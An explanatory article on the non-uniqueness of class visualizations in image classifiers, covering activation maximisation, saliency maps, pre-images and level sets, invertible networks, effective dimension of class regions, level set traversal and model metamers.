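# Non-uniqueness of class visualizations and feature synthesis in neural networks

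## Classifiers, class visualizations and saliency maps

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "goose", "dog" or "ship". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by training on labelled photographs. There are usually millions of weights, and reading them reveals almost nothing about what makes an image count as a goose. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to work backwards through a trained network, from a class to an image. One method starts with a blank or random image and changes it little by little until the network's score for a chosen class is very high. The resulting image for "goose" may contain recognisable pieces of goose, so it can seem to show what the network has learned a goose looks like.

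A classifier maps an enormous space of images onto a few classes, so very many images receive the same class. Any method that goes from the class back to an image has to select one of them, and the selection depends partly on the network and partly on the method. The description above assumes that there is only one such picture and that the network alone determines it, so that assumption needs checking.

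### From pixels to a class

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel, so an image of 800 by 600 pixels contains 1.44 million numbers. A classifier returns far fewer numbers than it takes in. For example, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, takes in 3,072 numbers and returns ten.

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It does this once per class, with different weights each time. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from a computer vision course, gives an example with three classes and four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2.

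| Class | Weights on the four pixels | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
| Ship | 0.0, 0.25, 0.2, −0.3 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

(The lecture's ship score of 61.95 leaves out the bias.) These raw scores are the logits. Dog has the highest, so it is the predicted class.

To turn logits into probabilities, classifiers apply the softmax function. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides each result by their sum, so that the values add up to one:

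$$P_c = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}$$

Here $s_c$ is the logit of class $c$. The logits in the table are so far apart that dog gets practically all of the probability, so the lecture shows the step with logits that are closer together. Exponentiating 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each result by their sum gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. A class can also gain probability while its own logit stays the same. If the middle logit falls from 5.1 to 1, the probability of the first class rises from 0.13 to 0.89.

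A deep network has many layers of arithmetic before this last step. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function to it, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, is passed to the next layer. A unit is either a single neuron or a channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. The output neuron of a class is also a unit, and its activation is the logit of that class. In the four-pixel classifier, brightening a pixel by one step always changes the dog logit by the same amount, but in a deep network the non-linear functions make the effect depend on everything else in the image.

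### Building an input for a class

Neuroscientists have long studied single brain cells by looking for the stimulus that makes a cell fire most. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey, traces the search for these "preferred stimuli" back to Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats in the 1950s. Researchers can do the same with an artificial network by running many photographs through it and keeping those that activate a unit most. But if the top photograph shows a bird on a branch, as in the survey's example, it is unclear whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch.

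Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed to drop the photographs and search the space of all possible inputs. They named the technique activation maximisation. Write $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit on input $x$, with the weights of the network held fixed. The objective is then

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\ a(x) \quad \text{subject to } \|x\| = \rho$$

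The method searches all inputs of a fixed size $\rho$ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values) for the one with the highest activation. Fixing the size prevents the search from raising the activation merely by scaling up the input. Erhan and colleagues argued that a pattern to which a unit responds maximally could be a good first-order representation of what the unit does.

Nobody can check every input, so the search goes by gradient ascent. The gradient is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the activation would change if that value rose slightly. Starting from some input $x_0$, often random noise, the procedure takes repeated small steps in the direction of the gradient:

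$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The researcher chooses the step size $\epsilon$ and when to stop. In the 2009 procedure, each step also ended with rescaling the input to the fixed size. Activation maximisation uses almost the same method as training a network, but it adjusts an image while keeping the weights unchanged, instead of adjusting the weights to suit the images.

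In the four-pixel classifier, the gradient of the dog logit is the list of dog weights, 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0.0, for every image. If the image's Euclidean norm is held at its original value of about 239, gradient ascent raises the dog logit from 437.9 to about 694 and ends at pixel values of roughly 124, 107, 174 and 0. The resulting class visualization for "dog" has a bright third pixel and a black fourth one.

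Erhan and colleagues looked at units inside networks that had learned without labels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to the class outputs of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and so produced what are now called class visualizations. For an image $I$ and a class $c$ with logit $S_c(I)$, they looked for

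$$\arg\max_{I}\ S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

where the second term, a penalty on large pixel values, does the work of the fixed size and is a simple example of a prior, meaning anything that steers the search towards some images whatever the network computes.

They maximised the logit and not the softmax probability because the probability of a class can rise when the scores of other classes fall, as in the jump from 0.13 to 0.89 above. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, also recommends logits but gives this reason less confidently, suggesting that it may just be harder to optimise through the softmax function. Nguyen and colleagues note a drawback of using logits. The objective does not suppress other classes, so an image built for "hartebeest" is likely to strongly activate the unit for "impala", a similar antelope, as well. The image with the most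 evidence for a class may therefore differ from the image that best distinguishes it from other classes, and anyone visualising a class has to decide first which one they want.

The 2013 objective is still in use. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) maximise class logits for networks that classify microscope images of tissue, then ask pathologists what they see in the results. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) also keeps the penalty term, and applies the objective where several parties train a model without pooling their data. It uses the logit reached at the end of the search as a sign of how well the model has learned the class, and the image is only a by-product.

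Activation maximisation is one form of feature synthesis, the general name for methods that construct inputs to show what drives a unit, a class or a behaviour.

### Weighting the parts of an existing input

The 2013 paper also introduced a method for analyzing existing images rather than generating new ones. Given a photograph that the network has classified as a dog, for example, the method ranks the pixels by their influence on the dog logit. The output is a saliency map, a grid of weights laid over the photograph.

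Simonyan and colleagues derived their map from the linear case. In a linear classifier the size of a pixel's weight directly gives its importance for the class. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The saliency map shows, at each pixel, the largest absolute value of $w$ across the three colour channels. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, which gives the derivative at the photograph. Synthesizing a class visualization uses the same derivative to change the image, and recomputes it after each change.

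Later methods compute the weights in other ways. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) describes one family, whose best-known member is Grad-CAM, that projects class-specific weights back onto the feature map of an inner layer, and another that passes the output score back through the network, dividing it up layer by layer. All of these, which the literature often calls attribution methods, assign weights to the parts of an existing input rather than generate a new one.

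Class visualizations and saliency maps are meant to answer different questions. *Feature Visualization* describes synthesis as a way to find what a network, or a part of it, responds to, and attribution as a way to find which part of an example is responsible for the response. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) distinguishes global interpretability, which characterises decision patterns across inputs, from local interpretability, which explains individual predictions. Class visualization aims for global interpretability and saliency for local interpretability.

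Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that the pixels with large derivatives are those that need to change least to affect the score most, and that such pixels can be expected to lie on the object. But a pixel's derivative measures how sensitive the score is to that pixel, which is not quite the same as how much the pixel contributes to the score. In the four-pixel image, the third pixel has the largest dog weight, yet the second pixel supplies 300.3 of the 437.9 points because it is much brighter. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on vision models, Fel (2025) also argues that attribution methods, such as these maps, show only where in the image a model finds its evidence, not what that evidence is. If a map puts all its weight on a dog's head, the network could be responding to ears, eyes or the texture of fur.

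Class visualization is meant to supply the missing "what". Simonyan and colleagues say it depicts "the notion of a class", independent of any particular photograph. Gustav and colleagues more cautiously write that a visualization depends on the architecture, the learned weights, the chosen layer and the optimisation settings, and that people should read it as a model-specific conceptual representation, not as a faithful reconstruction of how the model decides. Their view doesn't require a class to have a single notion to depict, as the earlier one does, but it leaves open how much of a given picture is due to the network.

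### Three things "non-unique" can mean

People who say class visualizations are not unique may be referring to any of three facts, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Many different inputs can produce the same class. If the fourth pixel of the example rises from 2 to 200, the dog logit stays at 437.9, because dog puts no weight on that pixel. The cat logit rises to 299.2 and the ship logit drops to 1.35, so the predicted class is still dog. This non-uniqueness is a property of the classifier as a function, and it exists even if no one makes a visualization. The set of all inputs that share an output is that output's pre-image. A useful classifier needs large pre-images. *Feature Visualization* notes that a network that recognises dogs should accept both a close-up of the face and a wider profile view, even though their pixels have little in common.

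The same network and class can produce different images when the procedure changes. For a deep network, the activation as a function of the image can have many separate peaks, and the starting point determines which one gradient ascent climbs. Erhan and colleagues wrote in 2009 that if different random starts lead to different images, one can average them, keep the one with the highest activation, or show them all. Each choice gives the reader a different impression. The constraint on the image also matters, even for the four-pixel classifier, which has no separate peaks. With the overall size fixed, its dog image was about 124, 107, 174 and 0. If each pixel can instead take any value from 0 to 255, with no other limit, the best image has 255 in the first three pixels and any value in the fourth.

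Classifiers with identical predictions can have different class visualizations. Adding 5 to the fourth weight of every class in the table raises all three logits by the same amount on any given image. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the predicted probabilities don't change for any image. But the dog weights are now 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 5.0, and the dog picture at the original size has pixel values of about 62, 54, 87 and 207, so the pixel that was black is now the brightest. Conversely, two classifiers with the same dog weights but different cat weights produce the same dog picture, yet label different images as dogs.

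These are easy to confuse. Under the fixed-size constraint, exactly one image maximizes the four-pixel classifier's dog score, and gradient ascent reaches it from almost any starting point. The classifier also labels a vast number of other images as dogs, including the one with the fourth pixel at 200. A researcher who got the same image from a hundred runs might wrongly conclude that only one image counts as a dog for the classifier, because the runs contain no information about how many others there are or what they look like.

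## How many inputs a classifier puts in one class

Counting gives a lower bound on the size of any classifier's largest class. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers that can each take 256 values, so there are 256^3072, or about 10^7398, possible images. A classifier that assigns each image to one of ten classes must put at least a tenth of them in one class, which is about 10^7397 images, compared with 50,000 in the entire CIFAR-10 training set.

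Many images must also share exactly the same logits. Computers usually store a logit in 32 bits, so a list of ten logits can take at most 2^320 values, about 10^96. At least one of these lists is therefore shared by more than 10^7301 images. At the usual ImageNet size of 224 by 224 pixels, there are about 10^362,507 possible images, and a list of 1,000 logits can take at most about 10^9,633 values.

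These bounds hold for any function with few outputs, including one that assigns classes at random, so they give no information specific to neural networks. They also don't determine what the images in a class look like, and nearly all of the 10^7398 images look like coloured static. Finding out what a class contains requires some description of the shape of its set of images.

### Pre-images, level sets and their dimension

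Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define three sets of inputs that a network treats alike. Write the network as a chain of layers, $F = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1$, with $F_i$ for its first $i$ layers, $F(x)$ for the logits and $D(x)$ for the class with the highest logit. For a given input $x$, the sets are

- the layer pre-image, $\{x^* : F_i(x^*) = F_i(x)\}$
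- the logit pre-image, $\{x^* : F(x^*) = F(x)\}$
- the class pre-image, $\{x^* : D(x^*) = D(x)\}$

Every layer after the $i$-th computes its values from layer $i$ alone, so two inputs with the same activations there have the same logits, and therefore the same class. The layer pre-image thus lies inside the logit pre-image, which lies inside the class pre-image. (The paper prints the last inclusion sign backwards.) The converse fails in the four-pixel classifier, where brightening the fourth pixel kept the class "dog" but changed the other two logits, so the image left its logit pre-image.

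It is also useful to group inputs by how confident the classifier is. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, write $f^j(x)$ for the softmax probability of class $j$ and define

$$L(p,j) = \{x : f^j(x) = p\}, \qquad L^{+}(p,j) = \{x : f^j(x) \ge p\}$$

$L(p,j)$ is a level set and $L^{+}(p,j)$ is a superlevel set. When $p$ is above one half, no other class can have a higher probability than $j$, so the whole superlevel set lies in the class pre-image.

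One can describe the size of such sets by treating pixel values as continuous and counting dimensions, the independent directions in which an input can move without leaving the set. For an input with $d$ values, the inputs that share one fixed value of a smooth score form a level set. If the gradient is nonzero at a point of this set, changing at least one pixel changes the score there. Adjusting that pixel can offset any small change to the other $d-1$, so the level set has $d-1$ dimensions near that point. Its directions are all perpendicular to the gradient, since a step with a component along the gradient would change the score. Fixing each further score generically removes one more dimension, so fixing $C$ independent logits leaves $d-C$.

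A classifier with three inputs and two classes is small enough to check by hand. Let its logits be

$$s_A = x_1 + x_2, \qquad s_B = x_2 + x_3$$

The input (40, 60, 30) has logits 100 and 90, so its class is A. The inputs with $s_A = 100$ form a plane, because $x_3$ can take any value and $x_1$ can rise if $x_2$ falls by the same amount. The inputs that also have $s_B = 90$ form a line, $(40+t,\ 60-t,\ 30+t)$. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 255, $t$ can run from −30 to 60, which takes the input from (10, 90, 0) to (100, 0, 90). The softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, $x_1 - x_3$, so they are the same everywhere on the plane $x_1 - x_3 = 10$.

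| Held fixed | Condition | Shape | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both logits | $x_1 + x_2 = 100$ and $x_2 + x_3 = 90$ | Line | 91 |
| Both probabilities | $x_1 - x_3 = 10$ | Plane | 62,976 |
| Class A | $x_1 > x_3$ | Half of the cube | 8,355,840 |

The same subtraction for CIFAR-10 gives 3,072 − 10 = 3,062 dimensions for a set of images with identical logits. For ImageNet at the usual size, it gives 150,528 − 1,000 = 149,528. Dimension is a local measure, so it doesn't show how much an image can change while staying in the set, or whether a person would notice the difference.

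### An invertible network

Exploring a logit pre-image is hard in an ordinary network because the layers discard information. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network, called a fully invertible RevNet, that discards nothing before the final choice of class. One can undo each of its steps exactly. A typical step splits its input into two halves, computes a complicated function of one half and adds the result to the other. The half used in the computation stays unchanged, so one can recompute the result and subtract it.

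This network turns $d$ pixel values into $d$ output values. $C$ of them serve as the logits, $z_s$. The other $d-C$, which the paper calls nuisance variables and writes $z_n$, play no part in choosing the class. To build an image with prescribed logits, take $z_s$ from one photograph and $\tilde z_n$ from another, and run the network backwards:

$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n)$$

The new image has exactly the same logits as the photograph that supplied $z_s$. Every choice of the $d-C$ nuisance values gives another image with these logits, which agrees with the dimension count above.

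Jacobsen and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task with known correct answers. Each input was a point in 100 dimensions on one of two spheres around the origin, with radii 1 and 10, and the network had to identify the sphere. After training on 500,000 points, it classified 100,000 new points correctly. Within the plane through a data point and one of the image-like recombinations just described, which they call metamers, they could still move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

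They also give an example of how a classifier can have perfect accuracy and still fail this way. The classifier computes a point's distance from the origin using only 99 of the 100 coordinates, and compares it with 5.5, halfway between the radii. A typical point on the outer sphere has only about a hundredth of its squared length in any one coordinate, so the computed distance is near 9.95 instead of 10, and the classifier is right. But if someone takes a point on the inner sphere and increases the omitted coordinate until the point lies on the outer sphere, the classifier still returns "inner". Test points drawn from the two spheres almost never reveal this error.

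On ImageNet, each recombined image looked like the photograph that had supplied the nuisance variables, sometimes with coloured artefacts, but had all 1,000 logits of the other photograph. The network's accuracy was between those of two widely used classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Its top choice was wrong for 29.5% of the validation images, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. The paper doesn't include ratings from independent viewers, but readers can check the images by eye because the two photographs show different objects.

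One might suspect that only invertible networks behave like this. So Jacobsen and colleagues also took a standard ResNet-152 (their appendix calls it ResNet-154) and changed one image by gradient descent until its logits matched those of another, minimising

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(G(x)_k - G(\tilde x)_k\right)^2$$

where $G(x)_k$ is the $k$-th of $K = 1{,}000$ logits. After 3,000 steps the images still showed their original content, with logits close to those of the other photograph. The match is approximate here and exact in the invertible network, but the failure is the same.

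The invertible network can also be used to test whether the unused variables, $z_n$, contain information about the class. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a second classifier that received only $z_n$ misclassified 0.34% of test images, compared with 0.39% for the logits. So the variables that had no effect on the network's answer still contained enough information to recognise the digits.

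Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy, the standard training objective, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. Once the logits contain enough information to classify the training images correctly, using additional cues barely reduces the loss. In one experiment they added a single pixel to each digit, at a position that gave away the class. A ResNet reached zero training error but misclassified 73.8% of the digits when the pixel was missing. They also tried an objective that penalises the network if another classifier can predict the digit from $z_n$. This raised the error when classifying from $z_n$ to 27.7% and left the error when classifying from the logits at 0.38%. Changing $z_n$ then altered a digit's style without turning it into another digit. The new objective changed what varies within the logit pre-image but not its dimension, which was still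 $d-C$. The evidence for this remedy comes only from digits.

### Distinct internal states and shared outputs in language models

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models almost never map two different prompts to the same internal state, which seems at first to contradict all this. A function is injective if different inputs always give different results. These models split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), compute a list of numbers at every token, and predict the next token from the list at the last one. The paper's claim is about this last list, called the last-token state.

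Nikolaou and colleagues' proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, because the model's components are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability zero. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because one can easily construct weights that give the two prompts different last-token states. Random initial weights therefore do so with probability one. The same holds for all pairs of prompts up to a maximum length, because there are finitely many. The proof then shows that after a finite number of gradient descent steps, the probability that the weights make any of these distances zero is still zero.

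The theorem concerns exact real numbers, so they also looked for collisions in practice. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about five billion pairs, they found none in any model or layer they tested. The smallest distance in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62, far above their collision threshold of 10^−6. They also recovered all of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each exactly from GPT-2 Small, given the states at every position, by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the computed state matched the recorded one.

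von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, repeated the search on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models. He found no collisions at full precision or when he rounded the activations to 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. He also stresses that the result depends on the set of prompts being finite.

Many prompts still lead to the same predicted next token. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^102 prompts of 20 tokens but only 128,000 choices of next token. Some token must therefore be the top prediction for at least 10^97 of these prompts. Likewise, in the invertible image network, each image has its own internal values, but many images share a class. Someone with the internal states can therefore recover the prompt, but the answer alone leaves a huge set of candidates.

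The guarantee also covers only prompts made of actual tokens. Researchers who synthesise inputs often let the input vectors take any value, including values that match no token. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that standard language models aren't one-to-one on unrestricted inputs, and that an input generated to reproduce a model's output need not resemble the original.

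Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, provide recent evidence that information can persist internally without affecting the output. *To See or To Please* (2026) replaced the image with a blank one in nine such models. A simple linear classifier could tell from the hidden states of every layer that the image was missing, yet the models still fabricated answers, at rates from 1.1% to 99.4%. The test covers only whether an image is present, so it doesn't show that the finer content of a photograph also persists.

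### How widely a class region spreads

The recombined images show that a logit pre-image contains very different pictures, but they don't show how much of image space a class takes up around a typical photograph. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues measured this in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) for superlevel sets, mostly with a threshold of 50%.

Ordinary dimension doesn't measure how far the superlevel set extends. If an image has a probability of 60% for "ship", any small enough change to its pixels leaves the probability above 50%. The superlevel set therefore extends at least a little in every direction and has the full 3,072 dimensions, just as the half cube in the three-input example had all three. A tiny ball around a single image would also have 3,072 dimensions. A useful measure has to distinguish directions in which the set extends far from those in which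 it is thin.

Fort and colleagues start from how flat objects intersect. In three-dimensional space, a random line and a random plane almost always meet, but two random lines almost never do. In general, flat subspaces of dimensions $a$ and $b$ in a $D$-dimensional space typically meet if $a + b \ge D$. They can therefore estimate the dimension of an unknown object by taking random slices of the space and finding the lowest dimension at which a slice reliably hits it.

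To make a slice, they took a training image $X_0$ from some other class and chose $d$ random perpendicular directions, the rows of a matrix $M$. The slice contains all images of the form

$$X(\theta) = \theta M + X_0$$

so a search within it can adjust only the $d$ numbers in $\theta$, although each of them affects many pixels. They then used gradient descent on $\theta$ to bring the network as close as possible to full confidence in the target class, and recorded the probability it reached. They repeated this ten times for each $d$ with new random directions and starting images. The value of $d$ at which the fitted curve crosses 50% is $d^*$, and their estimate of the effective dimension is $D - d^*$.

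For sets that aren't flat, the justification comes from a theorem by Gordon. Project the set onto a unit sphere around $X_0$, so that only the directions in which one can find it remain, and call the result $S$. Its Gaussian width is

$$w(S) = \mathbb{E}_g \max_{x \in S}\ g \cdot x$$

where $g$ is a random vector with normally distributed entries and $x$ is measured from $X_0$. According to the theorem, a random slice of dimension $d$ will very probably miss the set if $w(S)^2$ is well below $D - d$. Fort and colleagues define the effective dimension as $w(S)^2$. For a flat subspace of dimension $n$ this gives about $n$, as it should. For a ball whose radius is a tenth of its distance from $X_0$, it gives about $D/100$, or 31 for CIFAR-10, although the ball has all 3,072 ordinary dimensions. So effective dimension also depends on where one stands, and the published estimates average over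 many starting images.

A ResNet-20 with more than 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension above 3,000 for every one of the ten classes. This means that adjusting fewer than 72 randomly chosen combinations of pixels in a picture of a frog is usually enough to produce an image to which the network assigns a probability above 50% of being a ship. The search might miss a suitable image in the slice, which would make $d^*$ too large and the estimated dimension too small, so correcting this error would strengthen the result.

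A vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, also had class regions of high dimension. Better training generally increased the dimension. It rose with the number of training images, from 250 to the full 50,000, and with the width of the network. It fell when Fort and colleagues shuffled the labels so that there was nothing general to learn. These results suggest that a better classifier leaves a visualization method more images to choose from for a class such as "ship", though they are correlations across trained models.

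Ensembles were the exception, since averaging the probabilities of several independently trained networks both improved accuracy and lowered the dimension. For small ensembles, $d^*$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. The average can be high only where most of the networks are confident. Each network's region extends in different directions, so the overlap is smaller than any single region.

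### From a goose to a terrier without leaving the class

Balasubramanian and colleagues studied a different property of these sets, namely whether one can walk from a photograph of one class to something that looks like another while the classifier's answer stays the same. They call their method level set traversal. It starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target photograph, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step it computes the direction $\Delta x$ from the current image to the target and the gradient $g$ of the training loss for the source class, and removes the part of $\Delta x$ that lies along $g$:

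$$\Delta x_\perp = \eta\left(\Delta x - \frac{\Delta x \cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\, g\right)$$

The method then moves the image by $\Delta x_\perp$, with $\eta$ (usually 0.01) keeping the step small. Because the level set curves, even a perpendicular step can lower confidence, so the method adds a much smaller step to raise it again. The method stops after 400 steps, or earlier if confidence drops more than 0.2 below that of the source.

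The three-input classifier can illustrate the projection, with (40, 60, 30), which is in class A, as the source and (10, 200, 200), which is in class B, as the target. The difference is (−30, 140, 170). Only movement along (1, 0, −1) affects the probabilities, and that part of the difference is (−100, 0, 100). Removing it leaves (70, 140, 70), and adding this to the source gives (110, 200, 100). The logits there are 310 and 300, so the probabilities are the same as at the source. The distance to the target has fallen from 222 to 141, and it can't fall further without losing confidence. Much of the distance remains because the excluded direction is one of only three dimensions. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 dimensions, and a direction unrelated to the difference accounts, on average, for one part in 150,528 of the squared distance.

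In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so the method is not guaranteed to get close to the target photograph. With a normally trained ResNet-50, it got close. The final image in the goose example looks like a terrier, and the network predicted "goose" with very high confidence at every stage. Over about 1,000 source images with five targets each, the typical difference per pixel value between the final image and the target was 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2 of 255 brightness levels.

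Adversarial attacks, which add small, carefully computed changes to an image in order to change its class, routinely produce images that look almost identical to a terrier photograph but get the label "goose". The results of level set traversal differ in how they connect to the source image. Balasubramanian and colleagues blended the source with the final image in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between them, and confidence in the source class stayed high along the whole line. On the line between a photograph of the class an ordinary targeted attack aims for and the image that attack produces, confidence fell to nearly zero partway.

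The superlevel set has been described as star-like, meaning that it contains a central point from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. Here the goose photograph is the centre, and a limb extends from it towards each target. This has been shown only for the images constructed in the experiments, not for every image in the superlevel set. The suggestion that there may be as many limbs as there are images in all other classes is an extrapolation from the sampled pairs. Confidence drops rapidly when a limb's line is extended slightly past its final image.

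To test whether the space between the limbs is also in the class, they examined triangles with the source image at one corner and two final images at the others. For each triangle, they sampled 66 blends of its three images.

| Model | Confidence on source | Mean on straight lines | Mean over triangles | Share of triangle at most 0.1 below source | Difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
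| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.046 |

DeiT-S is a vision transformer. The ordinary ResNet-50 gives about half of the inputs in each triangle nearly the same confidence as the source. The set of these high-confidence inputs is therefore far wider than a bundle of thin lines, but it isn't convex, since a convex set containing the three corners would contain the whole triangle.

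The robust models had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep the correct class when an attacker changes each pixel by up to 4 of 255 levels. The robust ResNet-50 was confident over a larger part of the triangles than the ordinary one, and Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that this training makes insensitivity worse. However, the robust model's final images were further from their targets, and high confidence is easier to reach across a triangle whose corners are closer together. Stopping the method after 200 steps on the ordinary ResNet-50 left its final images 0.052 from their targets and raised mean confidence over the triangles to 0.70. The robust model's mean confidence was still higher, at 0.83, even though its images were closer to their targets than that, so the conclusion holds for ResNet-50. It is less clear for DeiT-S, because the robust version's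 final images had visible traces of the source and its confidence was lower on both the lines and the triangles.

### The distance from natural images

An obvious objection to these numbers is that almost none of the inputs they describe would come out of a camera. A classifier learns from photographs, and the class it gives to static is an accident of training that doesn't matter to anyone who uses it on photographs. Fort and colleagues' figures support this objection. For a single CIFAR-10 class, about 98 directions account for 90% of the variation among the images, and the images have an effective dimension of about 4.5. The region that the network assigns to the class has an effective dimension of more than 3,000.

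The objection is right about the counting argument and largely right about effective dimension. Both describe image space as a whole, and a classifier could have enormous class regions and still classify every photograph sensibly. The objection is weaker against level set traversal, whose final images lie within a few brightness levels of real photographs, so many-to-one behaviour also occurs close to the data. But these images still contain a pattern computed for one particular network, which a camera wouldn't produce. They show that the region for "goose" comes very close to photographs of terriers, but not that it contains any. Finding one such image near a photograph also doesn't show what share of the nearby images the network misclassifies.

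Some evidence comes from images without computed patterns. In six examples from *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), three vision-language models, Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, all gave a wrong answer about an image with a confidence above 0.99. Removing the part of the image that the question was about left the answers practically unchanged, so an ordinary image and the same image with a region missing produced practically the same output. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the examples show that such insensitivity occurs in recent models, but not how often.

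Inputs far from photographs matter for class visualization even if no user ever submits one, because gradient ascent raises the logit whether or not the result could be a photograph. Unless another part of the procedure keeps the search near natural images, a visualization of the class "goose" can be any input the classifier puts in that class, including static and half-formed patterns as well as photographs of geese.

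## Inputs a model treats as the same and people do not

An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a model's output, or the activations of one of its layers, unchanged. Classifiers need some of the invariances that people have. An object classifier should still recognize a dog when the dog turns its head or the light comes from the other side, and a speech recognizer should recognize the same word in a different voice. Which invariances are wanted depends on the task, since a system that identifies speakers should respond to the voice and ignore the words.

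The network that kept classifying an image as "goose" while the image changed from a goose to a terrier was invariant to a change that any person would notice. Such an invariance is undesirable in a classifier, and it affects class visualizations differently from a desirable one.

A network may accept dogs from every angle, as its designers want, but this invariance makes a class visualization incomplete because one picture can show only a few of the many recognisable dogs in the class. An invariance that people do not share can make the picture unrecognisable. If the dog logit stays the same when a certain pattern covers the image, gradient ascent on that logit never removes the pattern, so the image can reach a very high logit while a person sees only the pattern. To learn how often this happens, researchers need a way to find a network's invariances without guessing them in advance.

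### Making a model metamer

Colour scientists call two lights metamers if they contain different mixtures of wavelengths but look identical. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to trained networks. A model metamer is an input that differs from a reference input but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer, so it lies in or very near the layer pre-image of the reference.

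To make one, they record the activations $A$ that a photograph or a sound clip produces at the chosen layer. They then start from white noise and change it by gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

where $A'$ stands for the activations that the changing input produces. Each metamer took 24,000 steps. A close match at the chosen layer carries through to the network's decision, while earlier layers can have quite different activations. Feather and colleagues deliberately left out any prior that would make the result look natural, because it would hide the invariances they were looking for.

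Gradient descent only approaches the target activations, so Feather and colleagues checked each metamer in two ways before showing it to people. First, its activations had to match those of the reference better than chance on all three measures they used (two correlation coefficients and a signal-to-noise ratio). They judged this against a null distribution from a million random pairs of training examples. Second, the network had to give the metamer the same class as the reference.

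Feather and colleagues then asked people to classify the metamers, rather than judge whether each looked identical to its reference, because people notice many differences that an object classifier rightly ignores. A metamer that showed the same dog in a new pose would look different from the reference photograph but would still pass the recognition test. If a network had only the invariances that people have for the task, all of its metamers would pass.

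### What people recognised

Feather and colleagues tested ten standard visual networks in two experiments. In one, 22 people classified metamers of five networks trained on ImageNet. In the other, 21 people classified metamers of five networks trained on larger collections of images. The reference images were 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

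Metamers from early layers closely resembled the photographs. Participants recognized metamers from deeper layers less often, and their accuracy was near chance for the latest layers. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise, and participants' answers to them had no reliable pattern. The networks still classified these images as accurately as the original photographs, as the second check required.

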